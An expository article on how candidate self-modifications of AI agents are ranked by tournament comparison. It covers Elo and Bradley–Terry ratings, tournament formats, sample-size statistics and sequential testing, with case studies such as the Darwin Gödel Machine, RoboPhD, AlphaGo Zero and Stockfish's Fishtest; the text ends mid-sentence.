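# Ranking candidate self-modifications of AI systems by tournament comparison

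## What is being ranked, and what counts as a real gain?

Tournament ranking is a way to decide which changes to an AI system to keep. A change to a system's code, prompts, tools or weights counts as a self-modification when the system itself or another automated process makes it. For example, a program that writes software can rewrite its own source code, a game-playing program can retrain its own network, and an outside program can do the same to either. People usually can't prove beforehand that a change will help, so they try many changes and compare the results. In a tournament, they set the resulting versions against one another and rank them by which ones win.

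An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, consists of a language model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and working procedure. The loop begins when the agent uses logs of tasks it failed to propose several edits to its own harness. One edit adds a tool that replaces a single line of text, whereas the old tool overwrote the whole file. Another makes the agent try each task several times and keep the best attempt. Each edit produces a candidate, a version that nobody has adopted yet. The candidates are then compared with the incumbent, the version currently in use, and perhaps with some older versions. Each comparison of two versions is a contest and ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A promotion rule determines from the results whether a candidate is adopted, for instance if it wins 60 contests out of 100. The promoted candidate becomes the new incumbent,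 and the loop runs again. A candidate that isn't promoted may still serve as a parent, the starting point for further edits.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop without ranking, in which several edits start from the same parent and the agent then rebuilds the compatible ones into a single descendant. The only checks are that the code is valid and runs. The paper calls the usual design "evaluate-and-select", a category that includes tournaments.

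### Three kinds of contest

In direct play, two versions compete in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero on games against itself and tested each new network in a match against the best one so far. Such contests between versions or copies of one system are called self-play.

Two versions can be compared without interacting if both attempt the same tasks and the higher score wins. In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) run three agents on the same 20 randomly drawn tasks in each round and treat every pair of scores as a contest.

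In a judged comparison, a language model, called the judge, picks the better of two candidates or of two outputs. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, show the judge the complete source files of two agents, but no benchmark tasks, and ask which agent is better.

The meaning of a win depends on how the candidates are compared. A Go program is built to beat opponents, so a win in direct play is a small sample of what its builders want. A win on a shared task set is evidence of a real gain only as far as the tasks measure what the builders want. A judge that reads source code is predicting performance that nobody has observed yet.

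### Relative and absolute measurement

A benchmark score is absolute, in that "solved 100 of these 200 tasks" makes sense without reference to any other version, whereas a tournament result is relative to a pool. The pool is the set of versions or outside opponents that a candidate competes against.

People often condense such results into a rating, a single number per version used to predict which version will beat which. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength and sets the odds that one beats another to the ratio of their strengths. Elo ratings express these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that only the difference between two Elo ratings affects the prediction, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes nothing. Even if each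 of ten successive versions rates 100 points above the last, the ratings therefore don't show how the tenth would do against anything outside the pool. Measuring that requires an anchor, a fixed outside reference such as a held-out test or an unchanging opponent.

Researchers in evolutionary computing met this problem long before language-model agents existed. In coevolution, candidates evolve against one another, so a candidate's fitness depends on who else is in the population. This is called subjective fitness, as opposed to objective fitness, which depends on the candidate alone. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) traces the characteristic failures of coevolution to uncertainty about whether progress in subjective fitness implies progress in objective fitness. Objective fitness is often unavailable, and Richter (2015), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity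 in games*, suggests generalization performance as one way to approximate it.

Relative measurement is less sensitive to which tasks are sampled, because two agents that face the same 20 tasks are equally affected by an easy or hard sample. Borthwick and colleagues note that an agent's raw accuracy can swing between 60 and 80 percent from one sample of tasks to the next, while the order of the agents stays fairly stable. However, relative measurement discards the margin of victory, so a win by 12 tasks to 11 counts for as much as a win by 19 to 4.

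### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored every version of their system on a benchmark. Several later systems build on their design or are compared with it. The name refers to the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results.

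It starts with one coding agent, built from a language model whose weights never change and two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds it draws a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores are more likely to be drawn and versions that already have children are less likely, but no version's chance falls to zero. The parent reads its own benchmark logs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code.

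The child is tested in stages because full benchmark runs cost too much. The first ten tasks show whether it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, children that passed this stage were tested on 50 more tasks. Those that solved over 40 percent of the 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two were then tested on more, for a total of 200. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent had two such drops, at rounds 4 and 56, so a rule that kept only improvements would have cut it off.

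The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, while the best agent scored about seven points higher on the tasks used to select it. With only 50 tasks, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but selection bias makes a gap in this direction more likely. The candidate with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have been lucky, so its score overstates its ability.

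Zhang and colleagues also state the assumption behind their design, that an agent with better benchmark scores is better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, because modifying itself is a coding task. The assumption does not carry over to other work, because an agent that improves at reviewing scientific papers has not thereby improved at rewriting its own code. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, an account of the system's successor, Hyperagents, reports that the original scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too.

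### Why use contests at all?

If a good benchmark exists and is easy to run, scoring each candidate on it is simpler than holding a tournament. Often no such benchmark exists. *AutoSG* (2026) studies programs that write solvers for expensive optimization problems. It has no test instances for scoring the candidate solvers, so a language-model judge compares them in an Elo tournament. In other cases, tasks are available but their answers are expensive to label, so *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses only 12 to 30 validation examples per benchmark. It also uses pairwise comparison instead of a numerical reward.

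An existing benchmark can also be too slow or expensive to use. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Fu and colleagues put a 50-task Polyglot evaluation at $6.00 and 2.6 hours of processor time, compared with 4.4 cents for one judged comparison. Ten comparisons per candidate would cost 44 cents, less than a tenth of the price of the Polyglot evaluation.

A benchmark may also be saturated. If the incumbent already solves 97 tasks out of 100, a perfect candidate can gain only three, and variation between runs may hide that gain. Direct play has no such ceiling, since the opponent improves along with the candidate. A contest on the same task set would not help, because both sides would solve nearly every task and mostly draw.

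Some systems have no outside opponent strong enough to test them. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that agents trained by self-play far beyond human performance "can only really be evaluated against each other". A relative measure is almost the only one available for these systems, which makes its faults harder to spot.

### What a real gain is

A candidate makes a real gain over the incumbent when it performs better on the tasks and against the opponents its builders intend it for, including those not used to select it. Winning a contest is evidence of a real gain, but it can be poor evidence.

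Coevolution researchers distinguish kinds of progress by the opponents used to measure it. Local progress is improvement against the opponents a candidate currently meets. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes historical progress, against competitors from earlier generations, from global progress, which also covers competitors from later ones. Researchers measure both with a "master tournament", which pits each generation's individuals against past and future rivals after the run has ended. They can also test candidates against opponents from a separate run of the same experiment. These opponents serve as a validation set because no candidate in the first run could have adapted to them.

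For agents that do tasks, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ask that gains be reliable across tasks, affordable to deploy, and effective on tasks that did not guide the search. They ran four improvement methods with two harnesses on two benchmarks and tested each of the sixteen final agents eight times on every task. Eleven of the sixteen had higher average success than the agents they started from, and eight of those eleven cost more per attempt. All sixteen solved some tasks that their starting agents had never solved, and failed every time on others that their starting agents had solved at least once. On 97 banking customer-service tasks, one agent's average success rose by 5.2 percentage points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover would appear even if the agent had not changed, because an agent that solves a task one time in five has about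 a 17 percent chance of failing it eight times in a row. Still, an agent's average can rise while it gets worse at some tasks, and a contest that records only the winner does not show this.

More attempts can also be mistaken for greater ability. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) revised a harness automatically, using the benchmark's own tests as feedback. On average over three language models, the revised harness solved 69.7 percent of tasks at the first attempt, against 67.6 percent for the original. When the unrevised agent made five attempts at each task and the tests were used to select a correct one, it solved 82.0 percent. Most of the apparent improvement in the harness came from trying several times. They also found that the revised harnesses carried over poorly to held-out tasks, so a final score on the tasks that had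 guided the revision overstated the improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better on this count. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and ran it on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. It scored 28.9 percent, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot and about twice the original agent's 14.2. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the original agent and 50.0 for the agent that had evolved there. Both agents made real gains under the definition above, but the SWE-bench agent's gain was much broader.

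When a system keeps modifying itself, the best version to use may not be the best version to build on. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues formed four pools of four agents and had each agent produce three successors by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any pool. With so few pools and successors, luck could have had a large effect on this result. Still, current performance and potential for further improvement are separate criteria, and a ranking by one should not be treated as a ranking by the other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) that is not yet peer reviewed, likewise lists better task performance, retained abilities and a better update procedure as distinct criteria.

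### How a win can mislead

A candidate can win its contests without any real gain in three ways. It may have been lucky, and the more candidates compete, the luckier the apparent best is likely to have been. The results may also not be transitive, forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A candidate in a cycle can beat the incumbent and still lose to versions that the incumbent beat. Or the candidate may have overfitted, exploiting weaknesses specific to the pool of opponents, the task set or the judge. More contests of the same kind reduce the effect of luck but do not remove cycles, and they can make overfitting worse if the results keep feeding back into selection.

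## How do wins and losses become a ranking?

A ranking depends on the tournament format and the rule for combining results. The format determines which versions meet and how often. The rule can be a simple count of wins or a fitted rating. A poor format or rule can put the wrong version on top even if every contest is fair.

### Who plays whom

The simplest format compares each candidate with the incumbent. This takes n contests for n candidates and is directly relevant to promotion, since a promoted candidate would replace the incumbent. It helps little in choosing among several candidates that all win. If the winner of each contest faces the next candidate, a good incumbent also has to win every contest to keep its place. A version that wins 90 percent of its contests against all the others has only about a 4 percent chance of winning 31 in a row.

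In a knockout, the versions meet in pairs and each loser drops out, so n candidates need n − 1 contests. One unlucky loss can therefore remove the best version. In a balanced bracket of 32, a version that wins 90 percent of its contests has a 59 percent chance of winning the five it needs to take the tournament. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) shows that when one strong player competes against equally weak ones, a balanced bracket gives the strong player its best chance and a schedule with one match per round gives it the worst. The order below the winner is also unreliable, because the two strongest versions may have met in the first round.

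A round robin, in which every version meets every other, avoids both problems but takes n(n − 1)/2 contests for n versions. *A simulation comparison of tournament designs for the World Men's Handball Championships* (2018) found that a round robin was the best format for picking the top-ranked team as winner, but it would take 276 matches with 24 teams.

The candidates can also all play the same k outside opponents, which takes kn contests. Because the opponents stay the same, builders can compare a version from round 3 with one from round 40 even if the two have never met. However, the results only show how candidates perform against those k opponents, and they stop separating the candidates once most can beat every opponent. Some tournaments combine formats. In *ArtifactArena* (2026), robots designed by AI systems must first qualify in matches against a cube, and the finalists then play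 a round robin.

When contests are scarce, the best format may be the Swiss system, familiar from chess, which pairs players with similar scores in each round and eliminates nobody. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments of 32 players under six assumptions about how far skill determines results. The Swiss system recovered the true order most accurately for a given number of matches, and a new opponent was a better use of a match than a rematch. *Tournament design* (2024), a review, reports that double knockouts are more effective, particularly when each pairing is a best of three. The two findings are compatible because these longer formats use more matches. Sziklai and colleagues assumed no draws and no cycles, so their conclusions may not hold for versions that beat one another in a circle.

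| Format | Contests for n candidates | With 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate against the incumbent | n | 32 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 31 |
| Swiss system, r rounds | rn/2 | 80 with five rounds |
| Fixed set of k opponents | kn | 160 with five opponents |
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 496 |

These counts matter most when every contest costs money. At the 4.4 cents that Fu and colleagues give for one judged comparison, a round robin among 32 candidates would cost about $22 and a knockout about $1.36. If the 32 agents have instead all attempted the same tasks, their scores can be used to decide all 496 pairings at no further cost. Those results are not independent, though, because one lucky run will give an agent wins over many others.

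### From results to strengths

In a full round robin, counting wins is enough to rank the versions, because they have all met the same opposition. It isn't enough when one version has five wins over weak opponents and another has three over strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by estimating all the strengths together. If π<sub>i</sub> is the strength of version i, the probability that i beats j is

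$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A version of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the standard procedure to a paper by Zermelo from 1929. It starts from any positive strengths and replaces each one with

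$$\pi_i' = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

where W<sub>i</sub> is the number of contests that i has won and n<sub>ij</sub> is the number that i and j have played against each other. The replacement repeats until the strengths stop changing. At that point, the model predicts for each version exactly as many wins as it has actually had. Newman's own rearrangement of the equation reaches the same answer about a hundred times faster on simulated data with 1,000 players. With a few dozen versions, either method is fast enough.

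The fitted strengths can also be used to predict contests that never took place. Suppose A has won three of four contests against B, B has won three of four against C, and A and C have never met. The model puts the odds at 3 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, and so at 9 to 1 for A against C. This prediction is reliable only to the extent that a single strength per version explains all the results.

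On the Elo scale, a version's rating R is 400 log<sub>10</sub> π plus a constant. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the expected score of version a against version b is

$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After the contest, the actual score S<sub>a</sub> changes the rating to

$$R_a' = R_a + K(S_a - E_a)$$

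The constant K, usually 16 or 32, sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, a version rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains 24 points. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only 8. In either case, the loser drops by the same amount. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the update is a small step of gradient descent on the prediction error, so it shifts both ratings in the direction that would have made the result less surprising.

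The order of the contests affects the ratings because the update runs after each one. If two versions start level and each beats the other once, the later winner finishes about 3 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two results puts them level. There is little reason to give recent results more weight when ranking saved versions of a program, because they stay the same, whereas a chess player's strength changes over the years. Refitting to the whole record after each round is therefore the better method.

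The simplest way to handle a draw, according to Newman, is to count it as half a win for each side, as *ArtifactArena* does. A more elaborate model, from 1970, adds a parameter for how often evenly matched players draw.

### Why a rating means nothing outside its pool

In the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling every strength leaves all the probabilities the same because the twos cancel. Only differences between ratings matter, so the analyst has to fix the zero point by convention. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes a version's strength its odds of beating an average member of the pool. The same version therefore gets a lower strength in a stronger pool.

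Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Auto-Research Arena*. They tested harnesses that direct a language model in research on making small language models more efficient, with nine objectives such as fewer parameters, less memory and shorter training time. They rated the harnesses in two separate pools, one running on Claude Opus 5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, with an average rating of 1500 in each. The top harness in the GPT-6 pool, GEAR, has a rating of 1835, and the top harness in the Opus pool, AutoScientists, has 1729. Even so, AutoScientists on Opus did better than GEAR on GPT-6 on six of the nine objectives, worse on two and equally well on one.

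Even within a pool, the rating gap between two versions depends on which other versions are included. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding many copies of an agent inflates the rating of any agent that beats it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time. The many close contests with copies of B outweigh the one lopsided pairing, so the error arises even without a cycle.

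Self-modification loops are prone to this because many candidates are small edits of the same parent. In the April 2026 version of RoboPhD, Borthwick and colleagues deduct 200 points from any new agent that gives exactly the same answers as an agent it competes against. They do this to keep the population diverse, but the penalty also stops exact copies from playing many more contests. The penalty doesn't apply to near-copies that differ on even one question.

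### Versions with few contests or no losses

A good new candidate may have won all of its few contests, in which case the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit has no finite estimate of its strength. Suppose a candidate of strength π has won all three of its contests against an average version of strength 1. The model gives that record a probability of (π/(π + 1))³, which keeps rising as π grows, so the best-fitting strength is infinite. The same happens when a group of versions has never lost to the rest. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the general condition for a finite answer. However the versions are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. A loop that improves steadily can break this condition because its later versions always beat its earlier ones.

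A regularised fit adds a little artificial evidence that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Newman gives each version two fictitious contests against an average opponent, one won and one lost. The candidate with three wins then has a record of four wins and one loss, which gives it a strength of 4, or 241 Elo points above the average. A candidate with a single win gets 120 points, and one with 30 straight wins gets 597. The fictitious contests matter less as real ones accumulate, and a candidate with one lucky win no longer automatically ranks first. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) also restores a unique solution by adjusting the data.

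Updating Elo ratings contest by contest never produces an infinite rating, because no single result can move a rating by more than K. However, newcomers enter at a standard rating, often 1500. A strong newcomer therefore needs many wins before its rating reflects its ability.

### RoboPhD, round by round

In January 2026, Borthwick and colleagues introduced RoboPhD as a system for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Each agent consists of a Python script, which describes a database, and written instructions for the language model that writes the query. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates new versions of both. The starting agent has about 70 lines, and the best evolved one has about 1,500.

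Each round compares three agents on the same 150 questions. The program draws five databases at random from the 69 in the training set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, and 30 questions for each. In each of the three pairs of agents, the one with the higher overall accuracy wins, and equal accuracy counts as a draw. The program then updates the ratings with K = 32. Claude Code reads the ratings and an analysis of the errors, writes a new agent, tests it on questions from an earlier round and revises it. The next round compares the previous winner, the new agent, and a third drawn at random from the two highest-rated others.

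Borthwick and colleagues give an example in which agents A, B and C score 65, 62 and 62 percent. Suppose all three start at 1500:

- A beats B. The expected score was 0.5, so A rises by 16 points to 1516 and B falls to 1484.
- A beats C. A was now the slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.523, so it gains only 15.3 points. A stands at 1531.3 and C at 1484.7.
- B draws with C. Their ratings were almost equal, so they barely move.

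A has gained about 31 points in one round and leads the others by about 47, so its predicted chance of beating either of them is 57 percent.

The agent with the highest accuracy in the latest round keeps its place, whatever its Elo rating, so Elo has a smaller part in this loop than the description "Elo-based selection" suggests. The ratings help fill one of the three places, inform Claude Code and produce the final ranking. From round 12 onwards, about 30 percent of rounds retest four existing agents without introducing a new one. Half of those rounds favour agents rated above 1500 that have played little, which partly makes up for how slowly Elo ratings adjust at first.

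### What a win leaves out

RoboPhD turns scores into wins, which makes rounds of unequal difficulty comparable. Comparing results by their order also works when scores have no common unit, which is why Lanctot and colleagues value it. For example, the units of the nine objectives in *Auto-Research Arena* include seconds, parameters and gigabytes.

Recording only wins and losses discards the margin of victory. If A had scored 92 percent in the example above, its rating would still have risen by about 31 points. On 150 questions, a lead of 3 percentage points is four or five questions, which could easily be luck, while a lead of 30 is 45 questions and almost certainly isn't.

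A simulation in the April paper gives an idea of how much information is lost. Borthwick and colleagues simulated three agents with true accuracies of 70, 69 and 68 percent and a budget of 600 tasks. With 30 rounds of 20 tasks, the best agent finished with the highest Elo rating 47 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent under single elimination, which does not carry results over between rounds. Accumulating results helps, but adding up the correct answers over all 600 tasks would do better still, putting the best agent first about 56 percent of the time by a normal approximation.

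The simulation favours simply adding up scores, because every agent takes part in every round and all rounds are equally hard. In RoboPhD, agents join at different times and face different questions, so their totals aren't comparable. It could still keep the margins by recording the difference between two agents' scores on the same questions, since a hard sample lowers both scores. Discarding margins is necessary only when the scores can't be put on a common scale.

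Borthwick and colleagues also credit Elo with handling cycles, although one number per version cannot represent a cycle.

### What RoboPhD gained, and whether Elo caused it

The evolved agents did better than the starting agent on BIRD's development set, whose 11 databases are separate from the training set. Accuracy rose from 69.0 to 71.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, from 65.7 to 69.2 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and from 57.2 to 66.1 percent with Haiku 4.5. Haiku, the weakest and cheapest model, gained the most, at 8.9 points. The evolved agent using Haiku scored slightly higher than the starting agent using Sonnet and cost less per query.

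In the official test, which the benchmark's own team ran, the evolved agent on Opus scored 73.67 percent, compared with 72.16 percent for the starting agent. Almost all of the gain came from the harder questions. Accuracy rose by 7 points on BIRD's "challenging" questions and fell by 0.3 points on its "simple" ones.

The loop as a whole therefore produced better agents, but the January paper includes no run that removes or replaces only the Elo rule. The gains might come as much from the error analysis, the testing of each new agent before it competes, or the skill of the model that writes the agents.

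The April paper comes closer with a variant called King-of-the-Hill. It drops the Elo tournament and sets one challenger against the current champion in each round, with draws going to the champion. Both versions of RoboPhD had a budget of 1,500 evaluations on each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Elo tournament | King-of-the-Hill |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, abstract puzzles | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Can't Be Late, cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 90.7 | 88.7 |
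| BIRD, text-to-SQL | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| DocFinQA, questions on financial filings | 50.4% | 47.9% |

Each version won on two benchmarks. Borthwick and colleagues call the competition "very close" but favour the Elo version, because it beat two rival systems on three of the four benchmarks, while King-of-the-Hill beat both on only two. This is weak evidence for Elo. The variant also has two agents per round instead of three and runs for about 25 rounds instead of 21, so even a clear difference might not be due to the ranking method.

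RoboPhD isolated one component, the testing and revision of each new agent before it competes. Removing that step lowered results on all four benchmarks, including by 9.2 points on DocFinQA and about 2 points on BIRD and ARC-AGI. There is no comparable result for the Elo rule, so RoboPhD's gains cannot be attributed to it. A clean test would keep three agents per round and the same number of rounds, but replace the ratings with another score, such as each agent's average lead over its opponents.

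## How many contests does it take to accept a change?

Two versions that play a limited number of contests rarely show their true win rate, the rate they would approach if they went on playing for ever. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the true rate is p, a single contest has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent contests divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

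$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two equal versions, the standard error of the measured win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 contests, 2.5 after 400 and 0.5 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many contests. About 95 percent of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a win rate two standard errors above 50 percent is a common minimum for taking a gain seriously.

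Near 50 percent, one Elo point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of expected score. A candidate 2 points stronger than the incumbent therefore scores 50.29 percent on average. For that lead to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.144 percentage points, which takes (0.5/0.00144)² or about 120,000 games without draws. The number falls with the square of the gain:

| True gain in Elo points | Expected score | Decisive games for a two-standard-error lead |
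|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 120,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 19,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Even these numbers are too low for a reliable decision. A candidate that is 2 points stronger will show a lead of two standard errors only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the lead as to widen it. The builders need about 327,000 decisive games to have at most a 5 percent chance of accepting an equal candidate and at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting one that is 2 points stronger.

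### Draws, paired games and shared tasks

The open-source chess engine Stockfish regularly tests for gains this small. Volunteers lend their computers to play the games, as Stockfish's *get involved* page explains. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces the results for a change that passed in February 2026. In its first test, the candidate won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286, a lead of about 1.5 Elo points over 89,472 games.

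Draws make the results less variable, because a draw is only half a point away from a win or a loss. Between evenly matched players, the variance per game is 0.25 without draws and about 0.13 when 48 percent of games are drawn. This reduces the number of games needed to detect a 2-point gain from 120,000 to about 62,000. The real reduction is smaller, because frequent draws in high-level chess also compress the Elo scale, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The same improvement in play then earns fewer points, which makes it harder to detect.

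Pairing the games reduces the number needed by about as much again. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours. If the opening strongly favours White, each version is likely to win once, so the pair comes out level instead of adding noise. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* therefore treats the pair as the unit, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. In the February test, the pairs' results varied about half as much as they would have if the games had been independent. With draws and pairing together, a 2-point lead reaches two standard errors after about 32,000 games.

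For agents that do tasks, the equivalent is to give both agents the same tasks, so that only tasks where one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. In the original version of RoboPhD, each round had 150 questions. If two agents that are each 65 percent accurate answered separate sets of 150 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. If they answered the same questions and only one of them was right on 24 (an assumed figure), the standard error would fall to 3.3 points.

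The lead of 65 to 62 percent in the earlier example is therefore less than one standard error. Two equally good agents that disagree on 24 questions will finish at least four questions apart about 54 percent of the time, and RoboPhD will record that as a win. It takes about 700 shared questions, or almost five rounds between the same two agents, for a true lead of 3 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

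The real error is probably larger, because the 150 questions come from only five databases. An agent that happens to suit one database gains on many of that database's 30 questions. If 5 percent of the variance in the agents' question-by-question differences lies between databases, the standard error rises from 3.3 to about 5.1 points. Spreading the same 150 questions over all 69 training databases would remove most of this extra error with little extra effort.

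### AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule

AlphaGo Zero produced a new network after every 1,000 training steps and matched it against the best network so far over 400 games. If the new network won more than 55 percent, it replaced the previous best and was used to generate self-play games for training.

A score of 55 percent corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and over 400 games it is two standard errors above an even result. A network needs at least 221 wins to pass, and one of equal strength gets them about 2 percent of the time. The rule also rejects most small but real improvements. A network 10 points stronger passes 7 percent of the time, one 35 points stronger about 48 percent, and one 70 points stronger about 98 percent.

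Rejecting small improvements did little harm in AlphaGo Zero because training continued from the latest weights whether or not the network had passed, so small gains could add up until a later network passed. An agent that edits its own code and discards every rejected edit would lose those gains. Under the same rule, it would reject 93 of every 100 edits worth 10 Elo points each.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, had no promotion rule. Silver and colleagues continually updated a single network and always generated games with the latest weights. The trained AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. With 100 games, the two-standard-error range runs from almost nothing to about 145 points. AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rule.

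Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, compared the two procedures more directly. They trained a small network from scratch with each for 12 hours, and the one trained without promotion matches beat the other by 100 games to 0. That score is too lopsided to be luck, but it has more than one possible explanation. Promotion matches forced the self-play machines to abandon unfinished games and restart whenever the network changed, and the same hardware produced over five times as many self-play games without them. This form of promotion therefore greatly reduced the number of training games, but the experiment doesn't show whether a promotion rule helps or hurts when both procedures get the same number. A single run of each is weak evidence on that point anyway.

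Training without promotion matches had a drawback too. In their main run, Tian and colleagues found that the network's strength varied considerably during training, so the latest network was not always the strongest. They still used pairwise comparisons to choose which version to release, although contests no longer decided which version generated the training data. The chosen network came from 1.29 million steps into a run of 1.5 million.

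They also warn about a bias in matches run on many machines at once. If the server requests 1,000 games and counts only the first 400 to finish, short games are over-represented, and candidates that win quickly look better than they are.

### Stopping as soon as the results are clear

Playing a fixed number of games wastes effort on candidates that are obviously good or bad. Stopping at the first lead of two standard errors can end the contest sooner, but it raises the error rate because each check of the score is another chance for a lead that large to arise by luck. Five evenly spaced checks raise a 5 percent error rate to about 14 percent.

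The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every contest without this problem. With decisive games, it works as follows:

1. The builders choose two hypotheses about the candidate's true win rate, for example 50 percent (no gain) and 55 percent (a gain worth having).
2. After each contest, the program divides the probability of the result under the 55 percent hypothesis by its probability under the 50 percent hypothesis. It takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio. A win adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, and a loss adds ln(0.45/0.50), or −0.105.
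3. If the total reaches the upper bound, the candidate passes. If it reaches the lower bound, the candidate fails. Otherwise the two versions play again.

The bounds depend on the error rates the builders will accept. If α is the chance of passing a candidate with no gain and β the chance of failing one with the full gain, the bounds are

$$\text{upper} = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

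With both error rates at 5 percent, the bounds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. At the upper bound, the results so far are 19 times as probable with a true win rate of 55 percent as with one of 50 percent.

This test takes about 530 games on average when either hypothesis is exactly true, whereas a fixed match with the same error rates takes about 1,080. A candidate that wins 65 percent of its games passes after about 120. The test takes longest for a candidate midway between the hypotheses, which wins 52.5 percent of its games, plays about 860 on average and passes about half the time. AlphaGo Zero used 400 games, fewer than this test's average, but its rule rejected about half of the networks that were 35 points stronger, whereas this test rejects 5 percent of them.

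### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers apply this test to each proposed change through Fishtest, their public testing system. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a developer submits one idea at a time and first tests it in fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes is tested again in games six times as long. If it passes again, the developer can propose it for inclusion, but the maintainers may still refuse it, for example if it adds too much complexity for a small gain.

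The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* page lists the hypotheses for each kind of test:

| Test | No-gain hypothesis | Gain hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New feature, fast games | 0 | 2 |
| New feature, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, fast or long games | −1.75 | 0.25 |

Test records from August 2026 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) still show the 0-to-2 and −1.75-to-0.25 pairs.

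These numbers are in normalised Elo, a scale that divides the lead in score by the variability of the results. It agrees with ordinary Elo for evenly matched games without draws or pairing. In the February test, draws and pairing had reduced the variability, so 2 normalised points equalled only about 1 ordinary point. According to the Stockfish project, the normalised scale is useful because the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen hypotheses, regardless of the share of draws or the set of openings.

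Because Fishtest's games include draws and come in pairs, it uses a generalised form of the test that estimates the unknown probabilities of the different results from the data. For small gains, the running total is approximately

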